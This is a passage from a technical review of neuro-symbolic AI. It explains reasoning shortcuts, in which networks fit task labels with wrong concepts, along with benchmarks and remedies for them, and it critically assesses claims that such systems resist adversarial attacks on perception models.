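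For addition, by contrast, only the correct mapping fits if the training data contain all pairs of digits. These include pairs of equal digits, such as two 7s with the label 14. Let r(7) be the network's reading of a 7. The label requires r(7) + r(7) = 14, so r(7) must be 7. The same argument fixes the other nine digits.

This argument assumes that the network processes one image at a time. A network that processes both images together could output "5, 3" for a 3 followed by a 5, and the sum would still be 8. It could map each of the nine pairs that add up to 8 to any of the nine, which gives 9⁹, or about 387 million, mappings that get this one sum right. For XOR, the number of mappings that give the right answers rises from two to 16.

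Other shortcuts discard information. Suppose each example has three images, the third digit is the sum of the first two, and training only requires the equation to hold. A network that reads every image as 0 meets this requirement, because 0 + 0 = 0. A person who noticed that a network had swapped two digits could fix it by exchanging their names, but renaming can't fix this network because it no longer distinguishes one digit from another.

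### Four conditions

Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts in a task as the number of mappings α that satisfy β(α(g)) = β(g) on the training data, minus one for the correct mapping. The rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture determine this number.

Shortcuts are possible when the rules give the same label for different combinations of concepts. The car's rule gives "stop" for a pedestrian, a red light, or both. If the training labels distinguished all four situations, including the clear road, each label would match only one combination of concepts, and no shortcut would fit the labels.

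The training data matter because a mapping only has to work for the combinations that occur in them. In their 2025 survey, Marconato and colleagues give the example of an adder trained on two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data removes every shortcut. The first new sum determines the value of the 5, which determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

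A designer can add a penalty to the loss, such as a reconstruction penalty, which is high if a second network cannot rebuild the original image from the predicted concepts. This discourages reading every digit as 0, because the second network could not then rebuild a 7. It does nothing to prevent swapped digits, because the second network can still rebuild the images from them.

Finally, the architecture limits which mappings a network can learn. Marconato and colleagues tested this on digit addition and on the parity of three bits, with every combination present in the training data. For each type of system they collected 30 trained models that fit the labels almost perfectly, and counted how many had learned a shortcut. When the network handled all parts of the input together, the results were as follows:

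| System | Three-bit parity | Digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% |

When the network had to process each part separately, the share fell to zero in all six cases. So the change of architecture prevented shortcuts, which complete data had not done. Shortcuts are easier to avoid in three-bit parity than in XOR on two digits, because swapping 0 and 1 in all three positions changes the parity and so gives the wrong label.

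Switching to another neuro-symbolic system helps much less. According to the survey, DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks agree on which label follows from a definite set of concepts, so any mapping that always reports definite concepts is a shortcut for all three or for none. They can still differ in how often training leads to a particular shortcut.

### What the theory shows

The survey also presents a 2024 impossibility result by Yang and colleagues. The result uses a quantity called knowledge complexity, which measures how tightly the rules tie labels to concepts. It is the number of concept combinations from which the rules do not derive a given label, averaged over the labels in the data. If there are n combinations in total, knowledge complexity is at most n − 1, and it reaches that maximum only if every label follows from exactly one combination.

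According to the theorem, if the knowledge complexity is below n − 1, some network has zero error on the labels and unlimited error on the concepts. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, so it grows without limit as the network becomes certain of a wrong answer.

The car has two concepts and therefore four combinations. Three do not lead to "go", and one does not lead to "stop". If half the images have each label, the knowledge complexity is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. This is below 3, so the theorem applies. It applies to almost any useful rule, since rules usually reduce many situations to a few decisions.

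The result proves only that a bad network exists, not that training will find it. It also assumes that the network can represent any function from inputs to concepts. Because of this assumption, the result covers digit addition, even though a network that reads one digit at a time can fit all the sums in only one way.

For networks restricted in this way, the survey reports a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues that limits how many concepts can be wrong. It applies when one network reads k separate images and the rules give a different label for each concept that all k images could share. Addition meets this condition because two 3s and two 4s have different sums, but XOR does not, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. When the condition holds, the share of wrong concepts is at most of the order of the k-th root of the share of wrong labels. With two digits and 1% of the sums wrong, the bound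 on wrong digits is about 10%, up to a constant factor. The guarantee is therefore loose unless the labels are almost perfect, and it loosens further as k grows.

Networks can also spread their probability over several mappings, for example by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" half each whenever either is present. The survey reports that, in probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, these mixed shortcuts disappear once there are no definite shortcuts left, meaning ones that use a single mapping. This assumes that each input determines its true concepts and each set of concepts determines one label. Counting the definite shortcuts is then enough to tell whether a task is safe in principle.

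### Measuring concepts as well as answers

Accuracy on labels cannot reveal a shortcut, so researchers need test images whose concepts are labelled too. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a suite of benchmark tasks for this purpose, ranging from digit arithmetic to visual puzzles and driving. It uses accuracy scores and confusion matrices, which show how often the network predicts each concept for each true concept.

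It also measures concept collapse, the extent to which a network merges concepts that should be distinct. If a network outputs only p of the m possible concepts, its collapse is 1 − p/m. A digit reader that outputs only five of the ten digits has a collapse of 0.5. The measure doesn't detect shortcuts that only swap concepts. A reader that swaps 0 and 1 still outputs all ten digits, so its collapse is 0.

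The suite also includes countrss, which estimates the number of shortcuts from the rules and the data before training. It translates the conditions on α into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. An estimate is necessary because the number of possible mappings grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts. Even so, the tool assumes that the network processes each part of the input separately.

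The 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues show how far apart the two kinds of score can be. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a network's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it detects. In the following results, 100 is a perfect score:

| Task | System | F1 on labels | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with 16 of the 100 digit pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
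| Addition with 16 of the 100 digit pairs | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Addition with 16 of the 100 digit pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Real driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

The addition task, called MNIST-EvenOdd, is designed so that a network can exchange even digits for odd ones throughout and still get every sum right. Eight of its training pairs contain only even digits and eight contain only odd ones, and a sum such as 12 can come from two even digits or two odd ones. The networks read each digit separately, which had prevented every shortcut when the data were complete, but they still misread nearly all the digits. Two of the three systems got almost every sum right despite these misreadings.

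The driving result matters more for practical use because it comes from real driving scenes. In the dataset, BDD-OIA, the system chooses among four actions on the basis of 21 yes-or-no concepts. The score of 39.4 is low partly because some concepts are hard to see or badly labelled. Even a network trained directly on concept labels scored only 60.3. The difference of about 21 points is a better estimate of what the system lost by learning its concepts from actions alone. The confusion matrices suggest that shortcuts are a cause, since for some actions the network reported the same combination of concepts whatever the scene contained.

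These results don't show how common shortcuts are in deployed systems, and according to the survey, their frequency in practice is hard to gauge. But researchers have found shortcuts in many standard benchmarks, and an experiment on the Pathfinder image task links them to weakness under attack.

### Remedies and their costs

Some remedies try to prevent shortcuts, and others only warn people about them.

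| Remedy | What it costs | What it does about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People must label concepts in the training images | Prevents those that contradict the labels |
| Multi-task training | Labels for another task that uses the same concepts | Prevents those that fit only one of the tasks |
| Prototypes | A few labelled examples of each concept | Prevents many, if the concepts look distinct |
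| BEARS | Training 5 to 10 networks instead of one | Leaves them in place but signals doubt |
| Constraint analysis | Explicit rules and a statement of the intended mapping | Finds them before training and suggests labels to add |
| Differentiable logic programming | A system built around one-to-one links between outputs and symbols | Prevents those that merge concepts |

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy, but the results are mixed. On the driving task, they raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its label score from 71.4 to 68.2. On MNIST-EvenOdd, adding them without any other remedy left DeepProbLog at 0.1 and Logic Tensor Networks at 0.2. The scores rose to 88.0 and 98.6 when Marconato and colleagues also added an entropy penalty, which encourages the network to use all the available concepts. Adding a reconstruction penalty as well raised DeepProbLog's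 score to 96.2 but barely changed that of Logic Tensor Networks. Semantic loss reached only 47.2 with all three remedies. The researchers suggest that this is because it predicts labels with a separate network, which is less constrained to use the concepts.

In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut would require labels for every combination of concepts. The driving task has 21 concepts, which gives 2²¹, or about two million, combinations. A large pretrained model could supply labels more cheaply, but the survey warns that such models make mistakes even on basic concepts, and the system would then learn those mistakes during training.

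**Multi-task training** produced the clearest success. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog and two other systems on three pairs of digits. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.0 when it learned only the sums and 37.6 when it learned only the products, but 99.8 when it learned both together. The other two systems reached 99.8 and 98.3 when they learned both. Training on both tasks helps because few wrong mappings satisfy both sets of rules.

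The second task has to be well chosen, though. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, the designer could also ask whether the first digit is greater than the second. This excludes the shortcut described earlier, but the network can still read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 4 and the 2 as a 1. Marconato and colleagues recommend multiplication instead and state that only the intended mapping then fits. That is not quite right for these two pairs, because a network that swaps the 4 and the 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. An extra example with two 5s would exclude this swap. It is less obvious what the second task should be for a car.

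**Prototypes** reduce the number of concept labels needed. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's 2025 method, people label a small set of examples for each concept. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the average for a concept's examples becomes its prototype. A new image is assigned to the concept with the nearest prototype. According to the survey, if the concepts form separate clusters, one labelled example of each can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full concept labels would. Handwritten digits probably meet this condition, but dashcam images may not, because one image can contain a pedestrian, a red light and much else. The survey lists prototypes as preventing all shortcuts on arithmetic and visual-puzzle benchmarks but not on BDD-OIA, where full concept labels don't either.

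**BEARS**, which Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed for cases where some shortcuts remain. It trains several networks and rewards them for finding different concepts that fit the labels. One network may report pedestrians as red lights, while another does the reverse. Their averaged output is then uncertain about both concepts but confident about "green light", on which the networks agree. A single ordinary network is usually confident about all three. According to the survey, BEARS made systems much better at signalling doubt about the affected concepts, and it did this better than other methods of estimating uncertainty.

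A single network often can't represent this uncertainty because most probabilistic systems assume that symbols are independent. Take the XOR task with a 1 followed by a 0. Swapping the digits gives the same XOR, so the network should give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of 0.5 each. If it treats the digits as independent, the closest it can get is to give each digit a 0.5 chance of being a 1, but that also gives "1, 1" a probability of 0.25, and "1, 1" has the wrong XOR. Training on the labels penalises this, which pushes the network towards certainty about one of the two readings. The diffusion models of van Krieken and colleagues drop the assumption, and the survey reports that they match or improve on BEARS with a single model.

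Knowing which concepts are doubtful also means less labelling, because people can label only those concepts. But while the system is running, the doubt is useful only if something responds to it. If a car's system cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a red light, the car should stop either way, but an ambulance in an emergency needs a rule for handling that uncertainty.

**Constraint analysis** is a way to check for shortcuts before training begins. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the search for shortcuts as a logic puzzle. In one of their examples, four network outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The only constraints are that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two add up to 3. A solver finds eight assignments that satisfy these constraints, and seven of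 them are shortcuts. Requiring the second output to be 1 leaves two assignments, and fixing the first output as well leaves only the correct one.

Takemura and colleagues prove that when each output has its own concept, ruling out reasoning shortcuts requires that no two concepts can trade places, but they give a counterexample to show that this isn't sufficient. Suppose three outputs should be 0, 1 and 2, and the rules only require each to be one more than the last, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but adding one to each value gives 1, 2, 0, which obeys both rules and is wrong everywhere. A general check therefore has to consider every kind of rearrangement. They prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected.

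The search was nevertheless fast on eight tasks from rsbench, taking about half a second or less on each, though it stopped counting at 10,000. The results for five of them were:

| Task | Shortcuts if outputs may share a concept | Shortcuts if each output has its own concept |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 1 | 1 |
| Addition with the digits 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR, a visual puzzle | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
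| BDD-OIA, driving | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

For the driving tasks and visual puzzles, the researchers encoded only two to eight artificial examples, so the full training data may well exclude many of these shortcuts. The method is also better at finding shortcuts than at removing them with few labels. Its repair procedure fixes one output at a time to its intended meaning, which amounts to asking someone for a concept label. On BDD-OIA it had to fix all 21 outputs. On MNIST-EvenOdd it needed to fix only two, but DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored poorly there with concept labels, so training may not find the right mapping even when little ambiguity is left.

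**Differentiable logic programming** represents logical rules as matrices so that a network can be trained through them. Takemura and colleagues report that a 2026 method by Takemura and Inoue uses it to reduce shortcuts by linking network outputs and logical symbols one to one. A strict link would stop a network from reading every image as 0, but it probably wouldn't remove every shortcut. In the table, requiring each output to have its own concept removed every shortcut in two of the eight tasks, and did not prevent the swap of 0 and 1 in XOR.

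### Trusting the names and checking them

Shortcuts break the transparency argument at the step where a person infers a concept's meaning from its name. The trace still records the calculation accurately, so a reader may be more confident in a false reason than they would be without a trace. Formal proofs have the same problem. A proof that the car stops whenever the concept "pedestrian" is true could be valid, but it would be useless if the network never reports pedestrians.

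Even correcting a wrong concept can turn a right action into a wrong one. Suppose a car correctly stops at a green light with a pedestrian ahead, but the trace shows a red light. An engineer reviewing the image sets "red light" to 0 and runs the rule again. The car now drives on, because "pedestrian" was also 0. The engineer can avoid this only by also checking the concepts marked as absent in the trace.

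However, the same image also reveals the shortcut, because the network's output includes a red light and anyone looking at the picture can see that there isn't one. In a plain network, an inspector would have to search the internal values for something that corresponds to a red light. With named concepts, an inspector can collect images of pedestrians at green lights, list the concepts the network outputs, and find the confusion in an afternoon. This takes far fewer concept labels than training does, because the labels only have to expose the error.

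If no concept labels are available, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several networks to high accuracy on the final labels and comparing their concepts. Networks that fit the labels equally well but disagree about what is in an image can't all be right. Agreement is less conclusive, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

How an inspector can fix a shortcut depends on its kind. If the network has consistently swapped two concepts, switching their names corrects both the trace and any later use of the network. If it has merged pedestrians with red lights, renaming can't separate them, and someone has to retrain the network with data or labels that distinguish them.

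## The argument that the architecture is robust by design

The robustness claim is about deliberate attacks, whereas reasoning shortcuts arise without anyone intending harm. The weaker form of the claim is that symbolic knowledge can help a network resist attack, given suitable rules and a suitable task. The stronger form is that joining a network to a reasoner makes the whole system resist attack, with no added defences. A few successful systems are enough to support the weaker claim, but the stronger one needs an argument about the architecture in general.

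### Who makes the claim

Surveys of the field mostly make the weaker claim. *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures* (2025) lists robustness among the things that neuro-symbolic systems "aim to provide". Acharya (2026) calls them "promising candidates" for real-world use in *A Comprehensive Review of Neuro-symbolic AI for Robustness, Uncertainty Quantification, and Intervenability*. Michel–Delétie and Sarker name vulnerability to attack as one of several weaknesses of neural networks that neuro-symbolic AI might address. Hakim, Adil and colleagues (2025) go further in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity*, a survey of 103 publications. They treat it as established that symbolic knowledge improves robustness to noise and perturbations. Acharya's account of robustness covers noisy inputs, shifts in the data and adversarial perturbations together, which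 makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the others.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has a programme called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). When it launched the programme, DARPA (2022) argued that machine learning lacks robustness, while symbolic systems can offer assurance but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. The programme description, DARPA's *ANSR*, sets the goal of trustworthy systems and defines them as, among other things, robust to "domain-informed and adversarial perturbations", which include deliberate attacks. But DARPA only "posits" that hybrid algorithms will deliver robust inference.

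DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the teams chosen for the programme. In a statement republished by the defence information centre CSIAC, programme manager Alvaro Velasquez linked trust to confidence that a system will operate safely and perform as intended. He said the agency believes that combining neural learning with symbolic reasoning is the key to this trust. The programme's aim of developing robust hybrids suggests that not all hybrids are already robust.

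Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) argue in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* that conventional networks are unavoidably vulnerable to attacks that change the meaning of a scene, and that a neuro-symbolic approach "promises to enhance robustness". They present this as early work on feasibility.

*An Introduction of Neuro-Symbolic AI and Its Significance for Cybersecurity* comes closest to claiming that the architecture is robust by design. It is a blog post by a practitioner, Dommari, for RSA Conference, a security industry event. Dommari lists "Strong and able to withstand attacks" among the benefits of the hybrid approach, reasoning that attackers have to trick both the pattern-based and the rule-based layers. But Dommari says only that this makes attacks harder, and reports no test of it.

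The phrase "robust-by-design" comes from Corallo and colleagues, who criticise the claim. They cite studies for the weaker claim that neuro-symbolic models may be more robust, and the benefits these studies report under noise and shifts in the data are evidence for it. None of these surveys, position papers and programme documents states outright that the architecture is robust by design. Researchers seem to assume this more than they defend it, though Dommari's remark about two layers shows why the idea is attractive.

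### Five premises

Dommari's remark and the defence that Hallyburton and Pajic propose contain most of the reasoning that the strong claim needs. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The system's outputs must satisfy the rules.
2. If an attacker changes what the network recognises, the change will show as a violation of the rules.
3. The system then rejects the output or moves it towards the truth.
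4. The symbols keep their meaning while someone manipulates the inputs or the training data.
5. The attacker cannot attack the added parts, which are the rules, the facts they use and the integration layer.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. A perfect check of the rules is useless if the symbol "pedestrian" no longer refers to pedestrians, which can happen even without an attacker, through reasoning shortcuts. The check is also useless if an attacker can edit the rules. Corallo and colleagues object that the integration layer gives attackers an additional target.

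### Systems that have to obey their rules

The first premise holds for DeepProbLog, Scallop and NeurASP, and for language models whose outputs must all pass through a solver or proof checker. It may not hold for designs that use the rules only in training or let learned weights alter the rules' effect.

Even in DeepProbLog, obeying the rules may not expose an attack. The rules for the digit adder and the self-driving car compute an answer from the predicted concepts, and no combination of concepts contradicts them. If an attacker makes the network read a 3 as an 8, the sum of that digit and a 5 changes from 8 to 13, which is correct for the predicted digits. If an attacker hides a pedestrian from the car, the network predicts "no pedestrian, no red light", and the car drives on, as the rule requires.

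The rules can expose manipulation only if they connect facts that the system could get wrong separately. For example, the rule that a traffic light is never both red and green reveals an attack that adds a false "green" to a real "red", but not one that replaces "red" with "green". Corallo and colleagues found a similar limit in their backdoor experiments, where the rules blocked an attacker's target only if it contradicted them.

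### Comparing two sensors

Hallyburton and Pajic get this kind of redundancy from a vehicle's sensors. Many vehicles combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. A camera image contains little direct information about distance, so an attacker who falsifies the LiDAR data can make another vehicle appear closer or farther away along the camera's line of sight without creating an obvious conflict between the two sensors. In one such attack they show, a car's apparent position moved by more than 40 metres. The car's outline at the false position, projected into the image, still overlapped with the camera's detection by over 0.9 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so ordinary checks that compare one object at a time would miss the attack.

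They propose comparing relations between objects instead. Each sensor's data yields a scene graph, a list of objects with relations such as "in front of" or "near". In one simulated scene with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck, a general-purpose vision-language model built one graph from the camera image, and geometric rules built the other from the LiDAR data. The two graphs matched until the researchers moved the van in the LiDAR data. The graphs then differed on the van's position relative to the truck, which exposed the attack.

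The check works because the attacker has not falsified the camera image. Hallyburton and Pajic say that comparing sensors helps if attackers cannot consistently compromise all of them at once. The graphs are also coarse, so a smaller shift that left the van in front of the truck and at a similar distance might not change any relation. A few case studies can't show how often the method would catch attacks or raise false alarms.

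The argument also requires the system to act on a contradiction once it has detected one. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest that an anomaly detector could reject an unrealistic scene or guide its correction. Such a detector is an added defence that a plain DeepProbLog program does not have.

Rejection has a drawback, since the vehicle still has to act. DARPA notes that frequently using a fallback, such as a simpler backup controller, may keep a system safe but compromises its ability to complete a mission. An attacker who only wants to stop a vehicle could therefore succeed by triggering rejections.

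### How a true rule can spread an error

The other option is to replace the inconsistent output with a consistent one. Teso (2020), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, works through an example in which this makes an attack more damaging. A system reads two handwritten digits, each from 1 to 4, and knows that they add up to 5. The only valid answers are (1,4), (2,3), (3,2) and (4,1). For images z₁ and z₂, the probability of digits x₁ and x₂ is

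P(x₁, x₂ | z₁, z₂, rule) = P(x₁ | z₁) × P(x₂ | z₂) / Z if x₁ + x₂ = 5, and 0 otherwise.

Z is the sum of the products for the four valid pairs. Dividing each product by Z, which is called normalisation, makes the probabilities of the valid pairs add up to 1. The system answers with the most probable pair.

The images show a 1 and a 4. For the first, the network gives the digits 1 to 4 the probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The second image is hard to read, so the network gives a probability of 0.251 to a 4 and about 0.2497 to each of the other three digits. An attacker alters the first image so that its probabilities become (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0), and leaves the second image unchanged.

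| Pair | Product before the attack | Probability | Product after the attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,4) | 0.9 × 0.251 = 0.2259 | 0.90 | 0.1 × 0.251 = 0.0251 | 0.10 |
| (2,3) | 0.1 × 0.2497 = 0.0250 | 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.2497 = 0.2247 | 0.90 |
| (3,2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0.2509 | | 0.2498 | |

Before the attack, the rule helps by excluding invalid pairs. A system without it would also answer (1,4), but with a probability of about 0.23 (0.9 × 0.251) instead of 0.90.

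After the attack, the system without the rule answers (2,4), which has one wrong digit. The rule excludes (2,4) because the digits add up to 6, so one of them has to change. The evidence for the 4 is weak and the false evidence for the 2 is strong, so the system with the rule answers (2,3), the most probable valid pair. Both digits are wrong, and the system is as confident in them as it was in the correct answer.

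The rule in this example is true, so a more accurate rule would not help. Z measures how well the network's readings fit the rule. A sudden drop in Z might therefore serve as a warning, but here Z falls only from 0.2509 to 0.2498.

The result depends on the second image being hard to read. Suppose the network gives that image a probability of 0.97 of being a 4 and 0.01 of being each of the other digits. After the same attack, the product for (1,4) is 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097 and the product for (2,3) is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The system answers (1,4) with a probability of about 0.92, so the rule has undone the attack. The attack also lowers Z from 0.874 to 0.106, a drop that a monitoring program could detect.

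The correct pair beats the other if the second image favours a 4 over a 3 by a larger factor than the first image favours a 2 over a 1. In the clear case, these factors are 97 and 9. A stronger attack might change the first image's probabilities to 0.009 for a 1 and 0.991 for a 2. This would raise the second factor to about 110, which exceeds 97, so the system would again answer (2,3). A monitor could still catch this attack, because Z would be only 0.019, but the designer would have to add one. The rule alone favours the pair with stronger evidence, whether or not that evidence is genuine.

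Teso calls the example a toy and assumes the attacked probabilities rather than producing them with a real attack on a network. The example still shows that consistency does not always bring an output closer to the truth. Depending on the rules, an attack on one network could change any of the system's outputs, so defending a single network is not enough. Teso adds that attackers who know the rules might use them to find the smallest change that produces a chosen output. The proposed defence is to train the whole system so that the probabilities of competing answers stay far apart, which is likely to take a lot of computation.

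### When a system can correct a wrong symbol

Correction is more reliable if the valid answers differ from one another in many ways, because a damaged answer may then still be closer to the right one than to any other. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, use this idea to defend an image classifier. In a neural probabilistic circuit, a network predicts attributes such as colour and shape, and a probability model learned from data uses them to predict the class. The probability model replaces written rules, but the system still uses named concepts to get from an image to an answer.

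Chen and Zhao first proved a limit on how far an attack can shift the class probabilities of the ordinary version. The limit depends only on how much the attack shifts the attribute probabilities. Adding the probability model therefore does not reduce robustness, but the result gives no reason to expect the model to offer protection when the network predicts the attributes wrongly.

Their redesigned version tolerates some wrong attributes. A no-entry sign might have the attributes "red, circle, slash". If an attack makes the network read red as blue, most of the probability moves to "blue, circle, slash", a combination that may contribute very little to the class "no entry". The redesigned version groups each class's usual combinations with unusual ones that differ in only a few attributes, and counts the probability of the whole group towards that class.

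Suppose the only other sign is a blue square with an arrow, and each attribute has two possible values. The network gives the correct value of each attribute a probability of 0.9, and the attack lowers the probability of "red" to 0.1. The probability of "red, circle, slash" falls from 0.729 to 0.081, but the probability that at least two attributes are correct falls only from 0.972 to 0.828. The redesigned system uses this second probability, so it still identifies the no-entry sign.

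The number of wrong attributes that it can tolerate is

r = (d − 1) / 2, rounded down,

where d is the smallest number of attributes in which usual combinations from two different classes differ. The two signs differ in all three attributes, so d = 3 and r = 1. If the designer adds a sign that differs from the no-entry sign only in lacking a slash, d falls to 1 and r to 0, and the method loses its tolerance for every class.

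The same calculation explains Teso's example. Any two valid pairs differ in both digits, so d = 2 and r = 0. A single wrong digit always breaks the rule, so the system can detect the error, but the rule doesn't determine which digit to change. To correct the error, the system needs other evidence, such as a clear second image.

Chen and Zhao report that the redesigned system resisted three types of attack better than existing concept bottleneck models and kept its accuracy high on clean images. They also prove a trade-off between robustness and performance on clean inputs. The protection cannot come from the architecture alone, because the ordinary and redesigned versions have the same trained network and the same probability model and differ only in how they combine the two. Corallo and colleagues make a similar point about two other neuro-symbolic defences, one for traffic signs and one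 for event detection in data streams. The designers of both built the logic and training specifically to resist attacks on those tasks.

### Evidence from noisy and incomplete data

Some of the confidence in neuro-symbolic robustness comes from experiments with damaged data. *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques* (Rafanelli, Magnini et al., 2024) compared ordinary networks with networks given symbolic knowledge in one of three ways. KILL penalizes the network during training for breaking rules. KINS extends an existing network with modules that imitate the rules. The third method builds a Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Network (KBANN) entirely from the rules.

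The researchers used three datasets, on breast cancer, gene sequences and personal income. They damaged the training data by randomly removing up to 95% of the examples, adding random noise, or changing up to 90% of the labels at random, and repeated each experiment 30 times. Their robustness score measures how much of its original performance a network keeps as the damage grows. Dividing the score of a network with added knowledge by the score of the ordinary network gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 means that the knowledge helped. Three methods and three datasets give nine ratios for each kind of damage:

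| Damage to the training data | Ratios above 1 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing examples | 6 of 9 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Random noise | 3 of 9 | 0.995 | 1.01 |
| Changed labels | 4 of 9 | 0.95 | 1.67 |

Added knowledge helped most often when examples were missing, though the gains were small. Under noise, none of the networks with added knowledge differed from the ordinary ones in accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Rafanelli and colleagues conclude that the methods were not enough to improve robustness to noise. Corallo and colleagues cite the study as reporting benefits under data and label noise, which is more favourable than these results.

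The largest gain and the largest loss both came from KBANN on the gene sequences. With 90% of the labels changed, it kept an accuracy of nearly 70%, while the other networks fell to about 20%. But when most of the examples were missing, it did worse than the ordinary network. Rafanelli and colleagues attribute this loss to the rules, which identify only one of the three classes well. A network that relies heavily on rules is protected from bad labels, but it is also limited to what the rules get right.

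Hakim and colleagues highlight more recent evidence from KnowGraph, which combines weighted logical rules with a neural network that processes graphs. It scored 91.2% on data unlike its training data, on a measure where random guessing scores 50%. Hakim and colleagues also report that, in their examples, systems that connect their outputs better to security concepts and objectives tend to be more robust, but they warn that this rests on their own judgement of a small sample.

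Neither result shows that a neuro-symbolic system can resist an attacker. The methods that Rafanelli and colleagues tested do not keep an explicit reasoner in the running system, so the study could not test whether one would block manipulated outputs. They also studied imperfect training data rather than attacks. More fundamentally, experiments with random damage measure only average performance, whereas an attacker looks for weak spots.

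Teso's two-digit example shows how much robustness to random noise can differ from robustness to an attacker. Suppose random noise makes the network misread each digit 10% of the time, independently, with each wrong digit equally likely. The network then makes at least one mistake on 19% of the pairs. A single mistake always breaks the rule that the digits add up to 5, and two mistakes break it two times out of three. The rule therefore exposes about 98% of the misread pairs, so the system would look very robust in a test with random noise. An attacker who can control how the network reads both images would make it read (1,4) as (2,3) every time, and the rule would expose none of these errors.

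## Attacks with altered inputs

An attacker can try to fool a Scallop system using the same calculations that trained it. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this many times while keeping the total change to each pixel within a fixed limit. The calculation runs backwards through the program as well as the network, so it also takes into account which misreadings would change the answer. For example, if a system counts the 3s and 4s in a set of images, reading a 3 as a 4 does not change the count, so the attack pushes the system towards reading the 3 as some other digit.

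Richards and colleagues used attacks of this kind to compare Scallop systems with plain neural systems that had the same main network. In the digit tasks, the plain system passed that network's output to a small second network, which had to learn counting or addition from examples, while the Scallop system passed it to a program that already contained the operation. In the other tasks, the plain network predicted the answer directly, and the Scallop system derived it from concepts.

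Because their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes, it doesn't show how many answers are still correct. That figure is

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

### Counting and adding digits

The fairest test in which Scallop did better was counting how many of five images show a 3 or a 4, because both kinds of system do this well on clean images. On clean images, the plain network was 97.5% accurate. The Scallop systems were 98.1% accurate when they kept the three most probable proofs of each answer (k = 3) and 98.5% when they kept five (k = 5). Under attack, accuracy fell to 66.9% for the plain network, 89.3% for Scallop with k = 3, and 91.5% for Scallop with k = 5.

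The table shows the ASR for different numbers of images:

| Task | System | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 3s and 4s | Plain network | 5.4% | 10.0% | 31.4% |
| Counting 3s and 4s | Scallop, k = 3 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| Counting 3s and 4s | Scallop, k = 5 | 3.6% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| Adding digits | Plain network | 8.0% | 18.1% | 99.1% |
| Adding digits | Scallop, k = 3 | 4.5% | 6.6% | 10.4% |
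| Adding digits | Scallop, k = 5 | 4.9% | 6.7% | 11.3% |

The most striking figure, 99.1% for sums of five digits, is not useful because the plain network got only 28.3% of these sums right before the attack, while the Scallop systems got more than 96% right. Richards and colleagues attribute the plain network's low accuracy partly to how rare very large and very small sums are. For example, only one of the 100,000 possible combinations of five digits adds up to 0. The plain network had not learned to add, so the comparison can't show how well a network that had learned would resist attack. Sums of three digits are a better test, since all the systems got about 97.5% of them right on clean images.

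The attack success rates against Scallop rise with the number of images about as fast as they would if the program had no effect on the attack. If each image gives the attacker an equal and independent chance of causing a misreading that changes the answer, a success rate of s with two images should become 1 − (1 − s)^(5/2) with five. For the two Scallop systems, this predicts 7.8% and 8.8% in the counting task, where the measured rates were 9.0% and 7.1%. In the addition task, it predicts 10.9% and 11.8%, and the measured rates were 10.4% and 11.3%. For the plain network's counting, it predicts 13.0%, but the measured rate was 31.4%.

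Scallop's advantage probably comes from its program, which always counts correctly, rather than from rules that catch misread digits. An attacker can fool the digit reader in either system, but the plain system's learned counting is also vulnerable. Scallop's advantage depends on the designer knowing the exact operation in advance.

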